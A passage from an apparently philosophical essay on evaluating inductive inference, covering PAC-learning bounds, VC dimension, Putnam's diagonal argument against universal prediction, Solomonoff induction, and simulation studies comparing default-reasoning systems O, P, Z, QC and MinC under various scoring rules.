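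The bound shows how much an agent gains by restricting the hypotheses it considers. Suppose a cat notices 20 yes-or-no features of each animal. If it considers only rules that require some features, forbid others and ignore the rest, it has 3²⁰ rules to choose from, or about 3.5 billion, and needs 500 examples. If it considers every possible table of answers, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly 14 times the number of entries in the table. The cat then can't learn anything about one combination of features from the others, because it hasn't ruled out any table.

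The bound also gives a reason to prefer short hypotheses. An agent can write at most 2ᵇ hypotheses in exactly b bits, so each extra bit adds ln 2/ε to the number of examples needed, or about 14 when ε is 0.05. There are fewer short hypotheses than long ones, so it is less likely that a bad one among them will fit the data by chance. This is true even if short hypotheses are no more likely to be true.

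If no hypothesis is perfect, the agent can choose the one that fits best, but it needs more examples. About 2,120 examples are enough to estimate the error of all 1,000 hypotheses to within 0.05, with the same δ. This case is more realistic for birds, since any short rule about flying has exceptions.

The definition is a much stronger standard of correctness than convergence in the limit, but a low error doesn't make every inference from a hypothesis reliable. Suppose a learner adopts the rule "an animal can fly if and only if it is a bird", and the rule misclassifies 4% of animals. If birds make up 5% of animals and all the mistakes are about birds, then only one bird in five can fly. The inference from "bird" to "flies" therefore has a conditional reliability of 0.2, even though the rule passes a test with ε = 0.05. A learner that relies on this inference should measure its errors among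 birds only.

The guarantee also fails if later cases come from a different source, as when the cat learns in the garden and hunts at the pond. Glymour (2007) argues in *Trade-Offs* that statistical inference always involves choosing between assumptions that give stronger or weaker guarantees, and that data-analysis software often hides those assumptions from users in fields such as epidemiology and economics.

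### Harman, Kulkarni and the charge of excessive caution

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni brought this kind of learning theory to philosophers in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They drew mainly on the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who had found a way to handle infinite sets of rules, for which ln|H| is useless.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules with what we now call the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in a set can classify in every possible way. For example, the set of all rules of the form "an animal can fly if it weighs less than w" has a VC dimension of 1. A single animal can be classified either way by changing w, but with two animals of different weights, no w classifies only the heavier one as able to fly. Choosing the rule that best fits the data leads to the best rule in the set, whatever the source of the examples,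 if and only if the set's VC dimension is finite.

Harman and Kulkarni suggest that the VC dimension also explains why scientists prefer simple theories. Karl Popper had measured a theory's simplicity by counting its adjustable numbers. A sine curve of the form y = a sin bx has only two, but we can choose them to fit almost any set of points, so a good fit means little. The VC dimension of these curves is infinite, which correctly marks them as too flexible. Strevens agrees that the VC dimension measures this kind of flexibility, but doubts that it captures the simplicity that makes a theory a good explanation. Newton's theory of gravity seems simple and unifying, yet astronomers can reconcile it with awkward observations by assuming unseen bodies, as they did when they inferred the existence of Neptune.

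Strevens mainly objects that learning theorists are too afraid of failure. Suppose one method quickly finds the truth in almost every possible world but never finds it in a few, while another always finds it but very slowly. He thinks learning theorists tend to prefer the slow method.

Strevens's example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which Harman and Kulkarni discuss favourably. The rule predicts how well a new strain of bacteria will survive, for example, by averaging the results for the most similar known strains. Strevens does not object to it as a rough shortcut, but a science that adopted it as its final theory would have no laws or causal models, only an enormous and growing bank of data. He calls the attitude that could recommend such a science "paranoia".

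This is a good objection to demanding that a method succeed in every possible world. It has less force against Valiant's bound for a finite set, because an agent that considers only 1,000 hypotheses has already taken the risk that none of them is good. The bound is cautious only in that 199 examples have to be enough for every possible source. Strevens himself notes that learners who prefer speed to safety can also use the mathematics.

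The bound also partly answers his complaint about the aircraft. An engineer who has tested a rule on enough random cases can give the traveller a stronger assurance than that the method will eventually work. But the 95% is how often the method succeeds over many samples, not the probability that this particular rule is good given the data the engineer collected.

### Simple hypotheses that are hard to find

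An agent that needs few examples may still need a lot of computing time. Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed this in 1988 for hypotheses that join three descriptions with "or", such as "an animal can fly if it is feathered and light, or a bat and healthy, or an insect and winged".

With 20 features, there are about 3⁶⁰ hypotheses of this form, so 1,379 examples are enough for the usual ε and δ. The difficulty is finding a hypothesis that fits them. Pitt and Valiant proved that a fast method for learning these hypotheses in their own form would also give a fast randomized method for deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with only three colours so that no two linked points match. Most experts believe that no such method exists.

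Learning becomes easy if the agent may state its answer in a different form. The hypothesis about flying animals is equivalent to a list of eight conditions that a flying animal must meet, each taking one feature from each description:

- It is feathered, a bat or an insect.
- It is feathered, a bat or winged.
- It is feathered, healthy or an insect, and so on.

With 20 features, there are 9,920 conditions that mention one, two or three of them. The agent starts with all these conditions, and whenever it sees an animal that can fly, it deletes every condition that the animal does not meet. It then predicts that an animal can fly only if the animal meets all the remaining conditions.

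The new form allows far more hypotheses, so the formula now gives about 138,000 examples, roughly 100 times as many as before. But the agent makes fewer than 1.4 billion checks, which takes a modern computer a few seconds. It has saved computing time by using more data and a longer hypothesis. A cat with a short life and a small memory could not collect that much data or store a hypothesis that long.

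If the true rule has the assumed form, the method's only mistake is to reject some animals that can fly. The agent never deletes a true condition, so any animal that passes its test can fly. At first no animal passes, but more do as the agent deletes false conditions. The inference from "passes the test" to "can fly" is therefore always correct, and more data only increase its power.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

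Both definitions apply to an agent that considers a limited set of hypotheses. In 1963 Putnam argued that no method can learn every pattern, although some theorists have hoped for one that could. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who had spent decades trying to find a logic of induction that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the argument for a predictor that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. A sequence is computable if some program can generate it. Putnam's two demands on a universal predictor are as follows:

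- It learns every computable sequence, so that the probability it gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1.
- It is itself computable, so that a program can calculate its predictions.

No predictor can meet both. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor before any symbols have appeared, and choose as the first symbol one to which it gives a probability of at most one half.
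2. Show it that symbol, run it again, and choose the second symbol in the same way.
3. Continue forever.

The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and make each choice. But the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence.

We can try this on a simple rule that Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. After n symbols, of which k were 1s, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). At the start this is one half, so we may choose 0. The probability of a 1 is then one third, so we choose 1, which brings it back to one half, and we choose 0 again. If we always break ties this way, we get 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never learns it because it only counts symbols and ignores their order. A better predictor would learn this sequence, but the same procedure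 would produce another sequence that defeats that predictor.

### Why universal prediction cannot meet both demands

We can define a predictor that meets the first demand by combining all the computable ones. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) distinguishes two properties we might want such a predictor to have. A reliable predictor does well whatever produces the data, while an optimal one does nearly as well as any other method on any data. Optimality is attractive because it doesn't require assuming that nature produces only computable sequences.

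The combined predictor gives each computable predictor a starting weight and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each symbol, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave the symbol, then rescales the weights. A predictor's loss is one bit when it gives the actual symbol a probability of one half, two bits when it gives one quarter, and so on. If a predictor has a starting weight of 1/1,024, the combined predictor's total loss on any sequence is at most 10 bits more than that predictor's. If that predictor is always certain and correct, the combined predictor gives the actual symbol a probability of one half or less at most ten times, however long the sequence.

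This combination would be an excellent predictor if it could be run, but it can match every computable method only because it isn't computable itself. No program can list exactly the computable predictors. If one could, the combination would be computable too, and Putnam's procedure would produce a computable sequence that it failed to learn.

Ray Solomonoff in 1964, and later Leonid Levin, tried to avoid this by allowing a wider class of probabilities. A program must produce estimates that rise towards the correct value, but it doesn't have to calculate that value exactly or indicate how close the estimates are. We can list all the programs of this kind, including those that get stuck, and the weighted combination of their probabilities belongs to the same class. So Solomonoff and Levin seem to have found a universal method that is as computable as its competitors.

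Sterkenburg explains why this fails. The probabilities in question are those of whole sequences, while a prediction is the probability of the sequence with one more symbol divided by the probability of the sequence so far. As the estimates of these two probabilities rise, their ratio can rise or fall. For example, if the estimate for the longer sequence stays at 0.2 while the estimate for the shorter one rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

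He also proves that no other way of calculating the predictions would make them approachable from below. Suppose that one did, and that the predictor still learned every computable sequence. We show it only 1s until its rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passes one half. This must happen eventually, since the predictor learns the sequence of all 1s. We then show it a 0, return to 1s until the same thing happens, and continue forever. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half every time a 0 comes, so it doesn't learn every computable sequence. Letting estimates go down as well as up doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's original argument applies to that class, and similar arguments apply to every higher class of the same sort.

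An agent eventually has to stop improving its estimates and make a prediction. If it stops according to a computable rule, it is an ordinary computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies. If it doesn't, no program can carry out its method. Sterkenburg rejects the view that Solomonoff's proposal is the best compromise between the two demands, arguing that it fails both, and concludes that there is no universal prediction method. This seems right if we want a method that someone could use, since an agent can't use the combined predictor to make even one exact prediction. The predictor still works as a mathematical standard of comparison.

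Many of Solomonoff's followers think his theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, because it gives more probability to sequences that short programs can produce. Sterkenburg doubts this. We can define the same predictors without mentioning program length, and they learn every computable sequence because they give some weight to every hypothesis, not because they favour short ones. Advising researchers to approximate Solomonoff's ideal doesn't help much either, since every computable predictor approximates it under some choice of programming language. Sterkenburg recommends thinking carefully about which assumptions suit the problem.

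Restrictive assumptions can greatly limit a predictor's mistakes. Suppose a predictor considers only repeating patterns of up to 20 symbols, of which there are 2,097,150, and follows the majority of those that fit the sequence so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining patterns, so if one of them is correct, the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it runs. It can still fail indefinitely on a sequence designed to defeat it. Emeralds don't change colour in response to predictions, but a penalty taker who has studied the goalkeeper may well shoot the other way.

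## Weighing the criteria: simulations and scoring rules

Suppose two systems start from the same defaults. A cautious one yields 20 conclusions, all true, and a bold one yields 60, of which 10 are false. To compare them, we need to decide how heavily to weigh errors against truths. If a true conclusion earns one point and a false one loses c points, the cautious system scores 20 and the bold one scores 50 − 10c. The bold system scores higher if c is below 3 and lower if c is above 3.

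Choosing a threshold of reliability implies choosing how much an error counts against a correct inference. If a correct inference gains 1 point and an error loses c points, an inference that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A threshold of 0.95 suits an agent that loses 19 times as much from an error as it gains from a correct inference.

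### Simulated worlds

In 2012 Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn compared Systems O, P, Z and QC by computer simulation. Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, repeated the simulations with an additional score. Each run had four steps:

1. The program created a world with four yes-or-no features, and so 16 possible cases. It drew 15 probabilities at random between 0 and 1: one for the first feature, two for the second (with and without the first), and so on. Together these fix the probability of every case.
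2. It picked between one and four defaults at random as premises, from those whose true probability was at least a chosen minimum. The minimum ranged from 0.5 to 0.9999.
3. Each system derived every default it could. Defaults could join features only with "and", and no feature could occur twice in the same default, which left 464 possible defaults.
4. The program gave each conclusion a lower bound and compared it with the true probability.

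For System O, the bound was the probability of the least probable premise used. For the other three systems, it was 1 minus the total uncertainty of the premises used. Only Systems O and P guarantee their bounds. A bound from System Z or QC can be higher than the true probability, which counts as an error.

There were 1,000 runs for each of the 24 combinations of number of premises and minimum probability.

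### Four ways to score a conclusion

Schurz and Thorn first used three scores. If r is the bound and p is the true probability, they are:

- Advantage compared to guessing (ACG): 1/3 − |r − p|. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so random guessing should earn about zero.
- Price is right (PIR): r if the bound is not too high, and 0 if it is.
- Subtle price is right (sPIR): r if the bound is not too high, and p − r, a negative number, if it is.

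The last two are named after an American game show in which contestants guess the price of an item and must not go over it.

Thorn and Schurz later suspected that ACG and sPIR were too hard on bold systems, so they added expected utility (EU), which measures how much money an agent would make by betting on its conclusions. Someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if B is true and returns the stake if A is false. The price is random, between $0 and $1, and the agent buys whenever the price is below its bound r. It therefore buys with probability r, pays r/2 on average, and can expect to get back p:

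EU = P(A) × r × (p − r/2).

Suppose an agent infers that red birds fly with a probability of at least 0.9. Its scores depend on the true probability as follows:

| True probability | ACG | PIR | sPIR | EU, if A is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.045 |

The scores differ most in the middle row. The bound there is only 0.05 too high, which doesn't affect ACG and barely affects EU, but under sPIR the agent loses its whole reward. EU is the most lenient of the three scores that can be negative, because an agent loses money only if its bound is more than twice the true probability.

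PIR can't settle the question, because no conclusion ever lowers the total. QC licenses everything the other systems license, and Z licenses everything P does, so a bolder system can hardly score lower on PIR than a more cautious one.

### Which system did best

The conclusions that QC added to Z's had a negative total on both ACG and sPIR in all 24 combinations. QC's sPIR totals were far below even those of O and P, and its ACG totals were too when the premises had a minimum probability above 0.75. Schurz and Thorn concluded that System Z offered the best balance.

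Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, give detailed figures for runs with three premises, each with a probability of at least 0.9. If we add up their figures for worlds about as orderly as the earlier ones, we get these averages per run:

| System | Conclusions | Overestimates | ACG | sPIR | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 3.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.47 |
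| P | 3.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| Z | 26.5 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.79 |
| QC | 47.4 | 36.2 | 1.9 | −3.1 | 1.77 |

System Z comes first on all three scores, though only narrowly on EU. The table also shows that the safe systems infer little beyond the premises. Each premise follows from itself, so three of O's 3.1 conclusions are presumably the premises. System P adds one further conclusion about once every five runs.

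Z's lead depends on scoring errors by their size. Of the 23.2 conclusions that Z adds to P's, 16.0 are overestimates and 7.2 are not. If every overestimate lost c points, as in the opening example, Z would beat P only if c were below 0.45. But that rule penalizes a bound that is slightly too high as much as one that is far too high, and Z's additional bounds miss the true probability by only 0.14 on average. Thorn and Schurz imagine an oracle that overestimates every probability by 0.0001, which would be useful even though it is always in error.

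QC cannot be defended in this way. Of the 20.9 conclusions it adds to Z's, 20.2 are overestimates, and on average they are off by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thorn and Schurz explain that QC draws these conclusions despite known exceptions, as when it infers that penguins fly.

QC did better on EU in the 2013 simulations, where it tended to beat Z if the premises could have low probabilities. Thorn and Schurz therefore compared it with three methods that ignore the premises. One assigns a bound of 1/2 to any default that claims one feature, 1/4 to any that claims two and 1/8 to any that claims three, which are the average probabilities of such defaults. All three methods scored higher per conclusion than QC's additional inferences but lower than Z's. Thorn and Schurz infer that QC's gains come from EU's general reward for definite claims.

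This is convincing, but the same comparison also makes total EU look like a poor measure of a system. Thorn and Schurz report in *Ampliative Inference Under Varied Entropy Levels* that the method with three different bounds earned about 0.0204 per default. Over all 464 defaults, that is about 9.5 per run, more than five times the total for System Z in the table. This is no reason to abandon System Z, since an agent that uses it could also guess wherever it yields nothing. But because blind guessing can so easily earn the highest total, total EU mostly measures how many bets an agent is willing to make.

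### Orderly and disorderly worlds

Thorn and Schurz wanted to know whether these results depended on the kind of world that the program created. They measured its disorder by entropy:

entropy = −Σ P(w) × log₂ P(w), added up over all the cases w.

With 16 cases, entropy is 4 if they are all equally probable and 0 if one of them is certain. A law without exceptions, such as "all penguins are birds", rules out four of the 16 cases. If the other 12 are equally probable, entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6. A second law about the other two features leaves nine cases and an entropy of about 3.2. The worlds in the 2012 simulations had an average entropy of 2.88, and Thorn and Schurz consider worlds with an entropy below 2 unrealistically orderly.

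They ran 1,000 simulations at each of seven levels. QC's additional conclusions had negative totals at every level on ACG, sPIR and EU, and those of O and P had positive ones. The results for the conclusions that Z adds to P's were mixed:

| Entropy | Added conclusions | Overestimates | ACG | sPIR | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.29 |
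| 2.0 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 | 38.5 | 27.0 | 1.0 | −1.6 | 2.87 |
| 1.0 | 40.2 | 29.8 | −0.7 | −4.0 | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | 41.5 | 31.4 | −2.5 | −6.4 | 3.68 |

As the world becomes more orderly, Z yields more conclusions but their bounds get worse, with the average distance from the true probability growing from about 0.1 to about 0.4. EU still rises, because the "if" parts of the conclusions are true more often and more of the bets go ahead. At an entropy of 1.5, System P is better than Z on sPIR and worse on EU, so the choice between them depends on which score we use.

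Thorn and Schurz suggest lowering Z's bounds to correct for its overestimates, by an amount that depends on the entropy if the agent knows it. This seems sensible, although they left it to future work.

The simulated worlds differ from ours in a way that probably puts System Z at a disadvantage. System Z assumes that unmentioned features make no difference, but in the simulated worlds they usually do, because the program draws each of the 15 probabilities independently. If the features are "bird", "red", "small" and "flies", the probability that a small red bird flies is unrelated to the probability that a small brown one does. In our world, colour seldom affects whether a bird flies.

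The premises were also random, whereas people tend to state the defaults that matter and add the exceptions they know about. The restriction to "and" left the disjunction rules almost untested, though Thorn and Schurz think this leaves out few inferences of interest. Z would probably still rank above QC in more realistic worlds, because ignoring known exceptions is a bad policy almost anywhere, but the size of Z's advantage over P could easily change.

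### Testing the penguin's wings

System Z doesn't let penguins inherit wings from birds, and MinC, which adds up penalties for violated defaults, does. Thorn and colleagues tested whether such inheritance pays, using four premises and 5,000 runs for each minimum probability. These are the average ACG scores per conclusion:

| Minimum probability | Added by Z to P | In MinC but not in Z | In QC but not in MinC |
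|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.066 | −0.079 |
| 0.9 | 0.136 | 0.003 | −0.175 |
| 0.99 | 0.227 | 0.152 | −0.196 |

MinC yields almost every conclusion that Z yields. With a minimum of 0.9, it missed only 36 of Z's 133,602 conclusions and yielded 139,197 in total. Most of the additional conclusions were cases of inheritance. MinC had 5,225 more of these than Z, but they raised its total ACG score by only 17.7 points, so they were hardly better than random guesses.

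With a minimum of 0.99, MinC added 1,632 conclusions, and the number of overestimates rose by the same amount. Apparently every new bound was too high, though by only 0.18 on average.

Thorn and colleagues call MinC a promising way to go beyond System Z because its additional conclusions have a positive average at every setting, which is a little generous given how small the margin is at 0.9. But the random worlds were again a hard test. Penguins keep their wings because their bodies resemble those of other birds, and nothing in the simulated worlds corresponds to that resemblance.

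With a minimum of 0.5, QC had the highest total ACG score of all the systems, which doesn't fit Thorn and Schurz's earlier finding that QC's additional conclusions always lost points on that score. The average gain over Z was less than 0.01 per conclusion, so the two systems are probably about equal with weak premises.

### Levi's rule for accepting hypotheses

A scoring rule can also determine what an agent should accept. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed such a rule in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). The agent considers n rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and has a degree of boldness q between 0 and 1. It rejects every hypothesis whose probability is below q/n and accepts that one of the others is true.

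Suppose a cat hears a rustle in the hedge. The probability that it is a sparrow is 0.5, a mouse 0.25, a rat 0.15 and a frog 0.1. If q is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.8/4, or 0.2. The cat rejects the rat and the frog and accepts "it is a sparrow or a mouse", which has a probability of 0.75.

We can derive the rule by giving the agent one point if what it accepts is true, and q/n points for each hypothesis it rules out, whether or not it is right. Keeping a hypothesis open adds its probability to the chance of being right but gives up q/n points. The agent should therefore keep exactly those hypotheses whose probability is at least q/n. The expected scores for the cat confirm this:

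| What the cat accepts | Probability of truth | Points for ruling out | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Sparrow or mouse | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| Sparrow, mouse or rat | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Levi does not let q exceed 1, which ensures that an error never scores as high as a truth, however informative the error is. This is a weak safeguard. Each rejected hypothesis has a probability below q/n, so their total probability is below q, which guarantees only that the accepted statement has a probability above 1 − q. With q = 0.8, that bound is only 0.2. To guarantee 0.95, we would need q = 0.05, and the cat could not then rule out anything.

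Levi's rule allows the agent to combine everything it accepts, and it handles the lottery well. If each of 1,000 tickets has a probability of 0.001, the cut-off is at most 0.001, so the agent doesn't reject any ticket. But, as in Leitgeb's stability theory, the result depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. If the cat knows ten sparrows, each with a probability of 0.05 of being in the hedge, there are 13 hypotheses and the cut-off is about 0.06. The cat now rejects all ten sparrows and concludes that the animal is a mouse, a rat or a frog, although a sparrow is the most probable kind of animal.

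Levi accepted that what we should believe depends on the question we are asking. "What kind of animal is it?" and "which animal is it?" are different questions, and ruling out ten individual sparrows is a lot of progress on the second. Still, it is hard to see why an interest in individual sparrows should make the cat believe there is no sparrow in the hedge.

### Other lists of standards

Several philosophers have proposed lists of standards that overlap with correctness, power, tractability and simplicity. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman judged mental processes by reliability, power and speed. Power is roughly the proportion of the agent's questions that a process answers correctly. If the two systems in the opening example face 100 questions, the cautious one has a reliability of 1 and a power of 0.2, while the bold one has a reliability of 0.83 and a power of 0.5.

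Goldman gave no formula for combining the three standards, but in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) he assigned a value of 1 to a true belief, one half to having no opinion and 0 to a false belief. Compared with having no opinion, a false belief loses as much as a true belief gains, so c is 1. The bold system gets 70 points out of 100 and the cautious one gets 60. This scheme leaves out speed, and neither of Goldman's proposals accounts for how complex an agent has to be.

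Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), recommend reasoning strategies that are robustly reliable, feasible and aimed at significant problems. A robustly reliable strategy works in many environments. Bishop and Trout combine the three standards by comparing costs and benefits, so a reasoner should put effort where it will most improve accuracy on significant problems.

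Significance is a valuable addition, because if we only count true conclusions, "the dog is awake" counts as much as "the fence has 41 posts". But significance has no common unit, so it is hard to weigh benefits against drawbacks. Feasibility covers time and effort but only part of simplicity. For example, recognizing a face takes a person almost no effort but requires a very complex brain.

Gerhard Schurz and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2019 that we judge a method by its cognitive success, which depends on its validity (how well it does where an agent can apply it) and its applicability (how often the agent can apply it). Deduction has perfect validity, but outside mathematics its premises seldom settle what an agent wants to know.

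A method that takes too long in a situation isn't applicable there, so applicability can include tractability. The two factors don't directly cover the agent's complexity.

Multiplying two such factors can make the combined score very lenient towards errors. If validity is the proportion of answers that are right, the bold system scores 50/60 × 60/100, or 0.5, and the cautious one scores 1 × 0.2, or 0.2. The number of answers cancels out, so the score is the proportion of all questions that the system answers correctly. Wrong answers then don't lower the score, and a system can only gain by guessing whenever it has no answer. To avoid this, we need a measure of validity that goes below zero for bad answers, as ACG does.

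### When reliability requires ignoring evidence

Lehner (1989), in *Inference Policies*, describes a conflict between reliability and accuracy. He calls a system reliable if its degrees of belief match its success rates, so that 80% of the statements to which it assigns a degree of belief of 0.8 are true. This kind of reliability differs from the conditional reliability of a single inference, but it matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a system's reports.

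Suppose a system receives judgments from two experts, both reliable in Lehner's sense, and the first tends to give more extreme judgments. Nobody knows how much the experts rely on the same information, so the system cannot determine how to combine their judgments and remain reliable. It can be certain of remaining reliable by adopting the first expert's judgments and ignoring the second's.

Lehner also gives a numerical example. A system knows that a has a probability of 0.8 and b a probability of 0.6, but not how probable it is that both are true. It has to assign a degree of belief to every statement about a and b. Expected error here is the average squared distance from the truth, added up for a and b:

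| Belief in a | Belief in b | Expected error | Reliability over all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | No guarantee |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 | Guaranteed on average |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | Guaranteed on average |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Guaranteed exactly |

The most accurate beliefs have no guarantee, because the system would have to guess how a and b are related and could be wrong. In the second row, the system ignores what it knows about b and divides the probability of each case evenly between b and not-b, so it gives 0.4 to both "a and b" and "a and not b". Exactly one of these statements is true when a is true, which is 80% of the time, and neither is true otherwise. On average, then, 40% of them are true, however a and b are related. Similarly, b and not-b both get 0.5, and exactly one of them is always true.

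The guarantee lowers accuracy by only 0.01 here, but it depends on the system's mistakes about b and not-b cancelling out. If people only ever ask about b, the system will assign 0.5 to a statement that is true 60% of the time. Lehner recognizes this and values the guarantee only when nobody can predict which statements people will ask about.

The conflict also depends on requiring a single number for every statement. A system that may report bounds can give 0.8 for a, 0.6 for b and "between 0.4 and 0.6" for both together. It then uses all its information and guarantees everything it reports. But it has less power, because some decisions need a more precise answer.

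### One exchange rate or many?

William James argued in 1896 that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that people who weigh them differently will end up with different beliefs. If he was right, we cannot determine what c should be from logic and evidence. Levi leaves the choice of q to the inquirer, although he thinks of q as a measure of intellectual caution, not of practical interests.

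A single weighting of truth against error is useful because without one, a critic can't say that someone is too gullible or too timid, only that this person has different priorities. Goldman's values provide such a weighting by assigning 1 to a true belief, one half to suspending judgment and 0 to a false belief. But because these values treat truth and error symmetrically, they make an inference worth drawing whenever it is right more than half the time. This brings back the weak definition that lets an agent infer the sex of every bird it meets.

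Expected utility measures errors in money, but it doesn't provide a neutral rate because the rate depends on which bets are offered. Suppose an agent's lower bound on the probability of A is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.82. If prices for a $1 bet on A vary evenly between $0 and $1, the agent gains about 33 cents per offer on average. If they vary evenly between 80 cents and $1, it loses 1.5 cents. Bold systems therefore do better than cautious ones when many bets are cheap, but worse when every bet is expensive.

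The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the purpose for which we use a hypothesis has to determine how much evidence we need to accept it. We should demand far more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that a scientist cannot set the standard this way, because people will use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and an error would have different consequences for each. He thought scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

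Lehner thinks we should design a way of reasoning for the problems it will face, even if it fits no general theory of rational inference. In his view, default logics can lead to very improbable conclusions but still suit an environment that meets three conditions: its cues are meant to help people reach the right conclusion, an agent soon discovers any harmful mistake, and the agent can reverse its decision before serious damage occurs. A quiet junction with road signs is a fair example of such an environment.

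Some comparisons come out the same under almost any weighting of correctness against power. QC's additional conclusions are so often wrong, and by so much, that hardly any purpose could justify them when the premises are strong. But the choice between P and Z depends on the purpose. An engineer who needs a guaranteed bound should use P, while someone who wants a good guess about a red bird should use Z.

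Jeffrey's policy works for people who can report and use probabilities, but a cat needs some threshold for its beliefs. If stealing the dog's dinner gains the cat one point and being bitten loses it 200, the cat should require a success rate of more than 0.995 before it trusts the inference from "the dog's eyes are closed" to "the dog is asleep". When it stalks a sparrow, a failed pounce might lose only a quarter of the points that a catch gains, so it should pounce whenever its chance of success is better than one in five. But it would be strange to say that the cat should therefore believe it will catch the sparrow. A gamble can be sensible because failure does little harm, even if the prediction of success is unreliable, so a definition of reliability can let the purpose raise its threshold but should keep a minimum well above one half.
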